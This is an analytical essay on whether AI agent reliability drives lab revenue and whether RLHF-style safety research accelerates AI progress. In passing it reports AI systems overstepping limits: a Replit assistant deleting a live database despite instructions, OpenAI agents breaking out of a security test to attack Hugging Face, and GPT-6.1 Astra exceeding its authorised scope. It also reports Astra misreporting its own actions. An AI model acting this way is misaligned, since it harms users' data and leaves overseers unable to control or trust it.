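Customers may not judge an agent by its average reliability. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) claims that a single memorable failure can put people off an agent far more than the likelihood of failure warrants, and that higher average reliability doesn't help adoption while a catastrophe remains plausible. It proposes designing the agent's working environment to limit the damage a failure can do. In the table above, cutting the possible loss from $10,000 to $100 lowers the required success rate from 99.6% to 70% without any change to the model.

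The claim about adoption seems too strong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that coding assistants have spread widely while still being unreliable. It mentions a case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper attributes the spread of these assistants to programmers reviewing the output before it takes effect. It says an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person. On this view, reliability adds most to revenue where no one reviews the agent's work before it takes effect.

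### Measuring reliability apart from capability

METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete half the time. Its 80% horizon is closer to what a customer needs. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate as it works, its 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (the ratio of ln 0.5 to ln 0.8). An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could then complete tasks of a little over three hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about nine minutes with 99% reliability.

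The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is more informative than either alone. If a new model doubles both, it has probably simply halved its rate of mistakes, but if only the 50% horizon doubles, the model has learned harder tasks without becoming more dependable on easier ones. The 80% horizon also rises with ability, though, so it doesn't measure reliability alone.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to isolate reliability by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail a fifth of the time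 and asked the agents how confident they were.

From these runs they calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness to faulty tools and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often it breaks the rules it was given and how much harm that does

Their measure of consistent outcomes separates reliability from ability. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts on which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the other four scores 1. An agent that succeeds on every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but a customer can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't predict when the second will fail.

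Over the two years, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and many had trouble when someone reworded the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. If that holds generally, a lab can't count on bigger training runs to make its models consistent.

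A system is reliable if it does the task correctly every time and stays within its instructions. The newest models hardly improved at the first, but they broke rules much less often on τ-bench. Their confidence also matched their results better. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that an average can't hide rare disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be reliable, but current agents are far from that. Their results are limited because they used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what customers do, ran each with a single software setup, and had another AI model judge the safety violations.

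These results still make it harder to credit reliability with most of the industry's growth. Anthropic's revenue, for instance, grew fourteenfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If consistency improved only slightly over that time, it can't have driven most of this growth unless many customers happened to need a level of consistency that the models had just reached.

### What sellers and buyers say

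Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) also quotes Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas. She said that customers prefer Claude because it does what they ask, which "shouldn't really be a massive enterprise differentiator, but right now in AI, it is".

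Both of them sell Claude. Kahn's article has more useful testimony from Salesforce, whose customers in finance and health care pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. But security mainly means resisting misuse and protecting confidential information, and a secure model could still get a spreadsheet wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a broader survey by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI, though people who worry about a product may still buy it.

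Kahn thinks Claude wins business customers largely because it does better at tasks they care about, especially coding. Amodei doesn't claim that all safety work pays. Fortune (2025, later updated) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and that "we have all this safety stuff" that makes it harder. Although some of this work makes Claude more dependable for customers, some presumably just costs money.

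### The quarter of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, compared with 18% in the quarter before, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. This suggests that customers don't care greatly about whether a lab can control its models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work.

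The breach didn't stop people buying, but it could still have cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. If it reduced the quarter's revenue by 10%, growth without it would have been about 66%, which isn't absurd for a company whose growth had already sped up so much.

The episode is also weak evidence of how reliability affects revenue, because the agents broke out of a security test and no customer's own work went wrong. A company that uses ChatGPT to draft contracts might reasonably have concluded that the breach had little bearing on that work. Customers also had no obvious rival to switch to, since Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models that same month. The two labs' revenues grew at almost the same rate, so if customers punished either lab, they seem to have punished both about equally.

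Anthropic's growth did slow sharply that quarter, but thezvi offers other explanations. Customers disliked several versions of Opus and worried about data retention with the Fable model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Some commentators also attributed the slowdown to the season.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because unreliability stopped its release, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

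It was also the more capable model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. So improving an agent's ability to finish tasks can make it worse at staying within instructions, and reliability requires both.

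Under the delegation formula, this can leave a customer worse off. With the figures used earlier, an agent that succeeds 85% of the time instead of 80% is worth $7.50 more per task. But if its persistence also leads it to overstep once in a hundred tasks, and each overstep costs $1,000, the customer loses an average of $10 per task to oversteps, for a net loss of $2.50 per task.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also resumed the training it paused in September, after cutting its models off from the internet. Customers got the new flagship about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. In September, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of almost $50 billion a year, or nearly $1 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by 5%,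 an invented figure, the delay cost $120–320 million, or at most 3% of a quarter's revenue.

That is small for such a public failure, mainly because OpenAI could keep selling its older models. It also released other models in the meantime. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model for high-volume work such as invoice processing, came out in October.

However, OpenAI shelved the model before customers could decide whether to buy it, and they might have bought it eagerly for its greater persistence. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the breach, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new rules. Its decision shows that a lab may need a certain level of reliability before it can sell a model, but not how much more customers would pay for a model well above that level.

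OpenAI advertised consistency when it released GPT-6.2. It said that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's average accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, to 91%, if every question is equally hard and attempts are independent. OpenAI evidently thinks buyers want to know how often the agent is right on every attempt.

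OpenAI cut Astra's price per token by 20% on the same day and, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promised better results from fewer tokens. If revenue rises this winter, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether customers came for the consistency, the ability or the price.

### Other reasons for growth

At least four other causes could account for much of the labs' growth:

- **New abilities.** Amodei's claim that a better model could be worth ten times as much to a drug company belongs here, though he thinks the improvement would hardly interest 99% of consumers, The Decoder reports. Kahn describes a system built around Claude that cut the time the drugmaker Novo Nordisk needs to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes.
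- **Coding products.** PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in sales partly to its coding tool.
- **Lower prices.** OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win market share, according to Jin.
- **Sales through other companies.** Amazon built Claude into its cloud service, which made it easy for Amazon's customers to use Claude with their own data. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant help sell it to their clients.

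Reliability could be part of some of these causes. When Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps, its head of AI products called Claude's code "consistently impressive", which might be praise for ability, consistency or both. An agent that improves from finishing 36% of 20-step tasks to 82% will also seem to most people to have gained a new ability.

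The effect of price is easier to separate, and it hints at how much a failure costs in typical work. In the example with a $100 loss, each extra percentage point of success is worth $1.50 per task. If the model costs $1 per task, a 20% price cut saves 20 cents, about as much as an extra eighth of a percentage point of reliability would. That customer should barely notice the price cut. If price cuts brought OpenAI much of its growth, many of its customers probably use AI for work where a failure costs little, and they would pay little for extra reliability.

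A shortage of computing capacity also limits how much reliability can add to revenue. A more reliable Claude would have increased demand for Anthropic's limited capacity in 2026, but would have raised revenue only if Anthropic had charged more or obtained more capacity.

### New work or a rival's customers

A more reliable model can take work from a rival or win work that no AI company was doing before. Kahn's article gives an example of each. Microsoft had used only OpenAI's models in its Copilot office software, then found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations and switched, which moved money between labs. Figma's new product probably enlarged the market, because it gave Anthropic extra business while Figma kept using OpenAI's models for other features.

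The two labs' quarterly revenues give some idea of the balance.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 55% |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 37% |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 37% |

OpenAI's share is too low throughout because the companies count cloud sales differently, but the changes in share are still informative. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue would have been $3.3 billion higher if it had kept 55% of the total. Its actual revenue still rose by $1 billion, so Anthropic's gain came mostly from new spending rather than from money OpenAI had been receiving. The shares hardly changed in the third quarter.

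Reliability improvements shared by all AI companies should mostly enlarge the market, because agents would meet reliability thresholds that none had reached before, whereas one company's lead should mostly draw customers from its competitors. When Jensen calls dependability a "differentiator", she is giving a reason to choose Claude over another model, and she could be right even if AI companies' combined revenue didn't rise. Rabanser and colleagues found little sign of such a lead. The best models from all three providers had similar overall reliability, although Claude models were better at judging their own chances of success.

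The same reasoning applies to failures. If a breach at one lab makes companies wary of agents in general, every lab loses sales, so preventing the breach would have been worth more to the industry than to that lab. Combined growth slowed from 76% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, but Anthropic's exceptionally strong second quarter is enough to explain the slowdown without any loss of trust.

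### What share could be reliability's

Reliability's share of revenue growth is hard to measure because its effect multiplies with the effects of other improvements. Suppose AI systems can attempt 100 jobs and customers trust them with 10% of these. New abilities raise the number of jobs to 200, and better reliability raises the trusted share to 20%, so sales rise from 10 jobs to 40. Without the gain in reliability, sales would have been 20, so reliability seems responsible for two-thirds of the increase. By the same argument, new abilities are also responsible for two-thirds, and the two shares add up to more than the whole increase. Measuring growth by the logarithm of sales avoids this double counting and attributes half to each, because each change doubles sales.

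On this scale, if greater reliability accounted for half of Anthropic's twelvefold growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, it multiplied sales by about 3.5. That is hard to believe, because independent tests found only small gains in consistency and many other things changed. If reliability accounted for a tenth of the growth, it raised sales by 28%, which is easy to believe. A share of zero is possible, though hard to reconcile with what Salesforce's customers said. A defensible range is therefore from close to zero to somewhat under a half, and the evidence favours the lower part. This range is a judgement, since there is no published direct estimate of the share.

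Better reliability could add a lot to future revenue even if it accounted for only a small share of past growth. If reliability rose by only 5% and this raised Anthropic's sales by 28%, its share of growth would be a tenth, but the elasticity of revenue to reliability would be about 5. The past share depends on both how much reliability changed and how strongly customers responded, but only the strength of the response matters to someone deciding whether to work on reliability.

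A lab could measure how much reliability adds to revenue by giving randomly chosen customers a version of a model that differs only in how consistently it performs, charging everyone the same price, and comparing the two groups' spending after six months. It would need enough spare computing capacity to serve any extra demand. It would also need to know what those customers spent with other labs, because its own accounts would not distinguish work taken from a competitor from new work. A cloud company that resells several labs' models could see some of that spending.

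Anthropic knows how much revenue each model version brings in. If it published those figures by month, researchers could compare them with the results of repeated-run tests like those of Rabanser and colleagues, and check whether customers moved to the more consistent versions faster than you would expect from price and accuracy.

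## How far one piece of reliability research speeds up AI

On mid-range estimates, a lasting 1% rise in the AI industry's revenue lets labs reach a given amount of research compute about a day sooner. One person's research usually adds far less than 1% to revenue, and the labs would soon have done much of it themselves. But a method that every lab adopts could matter much more. AI safety researchers have argued since 2023 about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was such a method.

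### Christiano, Habryka and ChatGPT

In RLHF, one model learns to predict how people will rate answers, and a second learns to produce answers that the first scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He wanted a basic method in place before tackling harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

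That same month, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He accepted that RLHF made AI systems more useful, but gave several reasons to think it had hardly hastened dangerous ones:

- Other methods worked nearly as well. A lab could train a model to imitate good answers and fix the obvious faults with cruder tricks.
- RLHF would matter more to profits as time went on, but it would also become more certain that someone else would develop it.
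- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small.
- Holding progress back may only postpone it. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less now and then rush in when they discover their mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the post. He said RLHF was more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling since 2020. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, because the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

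Christiano disputed every step of this argument. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought GPT-4 would soon have shown them anyway. He also believed that OpenAI researcher John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have made something equally good without Christiano's work. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to sales.

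Christiano cited two OpenAI models as evidence that RLHF made little difference. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and trained its predecessor, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly. In comparisons he had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. But the older model also depended on human ratings, so the comparison can't show how well a lab would have done without them. Another commenter added that the two models may have had different initial training.

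### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Much of the disagreement about the $10 billion disappeared when Habryka explained what he was counting. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, so the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano thought that if OpenAI had never released it, powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka assumed that the new money would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as most AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically. Since he credited RLHF with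 at least half of ChatGPT's effect, his estimate for RLHF was at least 4–8 weeks.

In a footnote that he added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, or perhaps by a few days. (The two figures agree, as 0.3% of four years is about four days.)

Christiano also worried that Habryka's way of assigning credit would assign far too much in total. He reasoned that OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions and the invention of better model designs all affected investment, and that the investment credited to them can't add up to many times what was actually invested. But such credits can add up to more than the total, because if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each is responsible for all of it.

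Christiano himself gave a statistical reason why $10 billion wasn't absurd. When events are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If total investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each move it up or down by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

### Evidence since the exchange

Within weeks, Habryka thought he had new evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse than Christiano believed. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". This was evidence about the alternatives only if Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as the writer Gwern had guessed. Another commenter on the post thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

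The episode suggests that comparisons on ordinary tasks can miss a method's value to a seller. One commenter guessed that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers but more in avoiding terrible ones. Avoiding terrible answers may matter most to a company with a reputation to protect.

Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw how fast its audience had grown. That growth shows people wanted ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the reason.

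GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have impressed investors anyway, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most that long. It would have brought powerful AI forward by less, since the labs were already growing quickly before the boom. This makes the top of Habryka's range hard to defend, unless GPT-4 also needed RLHF to impress investors.

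The enormous investment since then is consistent with both accounts. Habryka was right that AI products could attract a great deal of money, and Christiano expected investors to notice what the models could do even without RLHF. The dispute depends on when they would have noticed without it, which later spending totals can't show.

### How many days extra revenue is worth

Suppose research compute grows by a factor of G each year and a more reliable product permanently raises the industry's revenue by a fraction r. Let ε be the percentage by which research compute rises when revenue rises by 1%. The labs then have (1 + r)^ε times as much research compute as they would have had. Ordinary growth would have produced the same increase after t years, where G^t = (1 + r)^ε. Solving for t gives the time gained:

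t = ε × ln(1 + r) / ln G

A reasonable middle value for ε is 0.4, which assumes that funding rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in revenue, and research compute by 0.65% for each 1% rise in funding. The 0.65 is the middle of the range estimated for the whole industry from chip prices in early 2026. The 0.6 is more of a guess, because Anthropic's own figure could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.83, and the industry's is probably lower than one successful lab's.

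If G is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute used in the largest training runs, a lasting 1% rise in revenue gains 0.4 × 0.00995 / 1.609 = 0.0025 years, or 0.9 days. A 10% rise gains 8.7 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year. If they stand in for the whole industry, a reliability improvement has to bring in more than $1 billion a year in lasting new sales to speed up AI by one day.

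The next table shows the days gained from a 1% rise under other assumptions.

| Rise in research compute per 1% of revenue (ε) | Compute grows fivefold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 days | 0.3 days | 0.5 days |
| 0.4% | 0.9 days | 1.3 days | 2.1 days |
| 0.8% | 1.8 days | 2.6 days | 4.2 days |

The gain is larger when compute grows slowly, because the labs would otherwise have waited longer for the same machines. Reliability research could therefore speed up AI more in a slump than in a boom. In a slump, investors might also want more proof of sales, which would raise ε.

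These figures are days of research compute, and models may improve by less. If research compute accounts for only half of AI progress, a day of compute produces half a day of progress. But better models increase sales again, and the loop's multiplier could eventually raise the 0.9 days to 1.1–1.5.

The formula can also check the estimates for ChatGPT. The $10 billion was already investment, so only the step from funding to compute applies, and its elasticity is 0.65. A lasting rise of 2–5% in investment speeds AI up by three to seven days, a little less than the one to two weeks Christiano gave for a rise of that size. If each dollar counts three to five times, as Habryka assumed, the gain is between nine days and five weeks. His estimate of 8–16 weeks also requires ChatGPT to have drawn in companies that would otherwise have stayed out of the race or joined much later, which neither he nor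 Christiano had a way to measure.

### Work that the labs would have done anyway

All these figures assume that nobody else would have made the same improvement. If a lab would have fixed the problem six months later, the researcher adds only six months of extra revenue.

Her effect then fades. When compute grows fivefold a year, the last six months account for 55% of all the research compute ever used. If revenue is 1% higher during those months, research compute is 0.4% higher, which adds 0.22% to the running total. If progress depends on that total, the extra compute puts progress half a day ahead. A year later the total is five times as large, so the same extra compute puts progress only a tenth of a day ahead.

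*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano by the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming that someone else would soon do the work. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, but before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little pressure to sell. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning. The idea seems obvious in hindsight, but a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew of it for a few years before it spread and labs started training models to do it.

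Conjecture also argues that a small early push matters more because progress is exponential. If a push leaves compute permanently 0.4% above its trend, the number of extra chips does keep growing, but the labs stay 0.9 days ahead of where they would have been. The time gained grows only if the push also raises the growth rate, for instance because AI systems already do enough of the research that better AI speeds up further progress.

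If a lab would have done the same safety research later, doing it now has less benefit as well as less harm. For example, a researcher who stops a lab's coding agents from deleting files prevents only six months of deleted files if the lab would have fixed the problem six months later. So "the labs would have done it anyway" is a good defence of a project only if its benefits are harder to replace than its effect on sales.

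In defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano argued that doing it early let researchers start sooner on whatever came next, while companies would have developed it by the time it mattered for sales. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected some of it to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

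### Whether more funding makes safety research harmful

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that practical alignment work, which gets AI systems to do what people want, can do harm by speeding up AI. It makes the systems attractive to customers, investors and governments. He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an offensive chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on page 19. He saw this as a dilemma rather than a reason for everyone to stop, because without such work there may be no chance of building safe systems.

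Nielsen goes further in his later essay, *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would give its owners, and eventually many other people, enormous destructive power. In his view, alignment research doesn't remove that danger and brings it closer by helping AI companies grow. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defences and institutions elsewhere.

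Nielsen doesn't estimate the size of the speed-up, though it affects whether the research is worth doing. A few hours' acceleration would be a poor reason to abandon research that substantially lowers the chance of disaster. But someone who accepts his view that alignment does little to reduce the main danger would see little benefit to justify even a small speed-up.

Another possible harm doesn't depend on money. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) discusses how people tend to use safer equipment more dangerously. In the classic example, a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely cancelled out car safety improvements by driving less carefully. A lab might likewise respond to a better safeguard by deploying a more powerful model, and the extra risk could in principle exceed the safeguard's benefit.

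When Trammell wrote, he thought safety concerns were hardly limiting developers, so a new safeguard would have changed little about what they deployed. He expected this could change, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that it has. If a better safeguard had prevented the two-week pause in August, it would have saved OpenAI more time on that training than the whole industry gains from a 10% rise in revenue. Research on keeping agents under control may now speed up AI more by reducing safety delays than by increasing sales.

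One reply from people who defend safety research is that companies have their own reasons to make AI reliable. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a LessWrong post, says companies act because of lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* claims that alignment techniques can even improve what a model can do, though the company has an interest in that claim. If the claim is right, labs have an even stronger motive to develop these techniques, so an outside researcher delays the labs less by staying away.

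Revenue also pays for safety research, but *AI safety needs startups*, another LessWrong post, cites estimates that the world spends about $250 on making AI more capable for each dollar it spends on safety. If a lab divided an extra $1 billion in that proportion, safety would get about $4 million. The ratio would stay the same, and the lab would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The extra safety funding could offset this only if safety's share rose with revenue, or if safety researchers made much better use of the money than capability researchers did. Nielsen agrees that labs spend more on alignment as they grow, but he thinks they fund the kind of alignment work that customers want.

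Another reply is that the money may go to a more careful company. *AI safety needs startups* mentions that Anthropic used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though it leaves open whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. This defence suits a researcher who keeps her results inside the lab where she works, since less careful labs can also use them if she publishes.

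Christiano also thought it generally unwise to slow AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters reject new ones. He added that the delay might not last, because investors would catch up later. He also said he would rather the first transformative models cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. Conjecture replied that revealing what existing models can do itself advances AI, because labs build whatever they learn into the next model.

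By the same formula, a failure that permanently cut the industry's revenue by 10% would delay research compute by about ten days, so people who hope visible failures will scare investors away might gain only a short delay. Even that might take a much worse failure than the Hugging Face attack, and people would suffer the harm it caused. A failure could do more by changing laws or priorities. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat, because warning signs lead companies and governments to try harder and an absence of warnings lets them relax. A researcher who removes the warning signs without removing the underlying danger may therefore leave everyone less safe, which is a reason to fix causes rather than appearances, whatever the effect on sales.

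### Which research brings in the most money

The funding effect is largest for research that is general, early, hard to replace and easy to sell.

A general method helps every lab and enlarges the whole market. If it raises the industry's revenue by 1%, it speeds up AI by 0.9 days. An improvement that only Anthropic can use speeds up AI by about seven hours if it raises Anthropic's revenue by 1% and half the new sales are taken from competitors. Publishing a method therefore tends to increase the funding effect, most of all when it is published years before the labs would have found it.

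RLHF was general, early and easy to sell. Christiano and Habryka disagreed mainly about whether it was also hard to replace. A better way of making agents consistent over long tasks could have all four properties today, although large labs now have far more people looking for such a method than they had in 2017.

Research that no customer will pay for does almost nothing to fund larger training runs. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that investors who back safety startups for the returns help AI spread as a side effect. It also argues that profit alone is unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival. Labs have less reason to do research that customers won't pay for, so an outsider who does it adds more. But its usefulness may be harder to judge, because researchers can't yet test much of it on real systems.

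Suppose a researcher finds a way to stop coding agents from deleting files, six months before Anthropic would have found it without her. Suppose also that her fix raises Anthropic's revenue by 0.1%, or $68 million a year, and that half of this comes from competitors. After those six months, she would have brought AI forward by about 23 minutes, and a year later that gain would have shrunk to less than five. A hundred such projects would bring it forward by about a day and a half at six months. Those minutes would outweigh six months of prevented file loss only if she were very pessimistic about faster AI. A stronger reason for her to choose the question about future systems instead is that nobody else may work on it.
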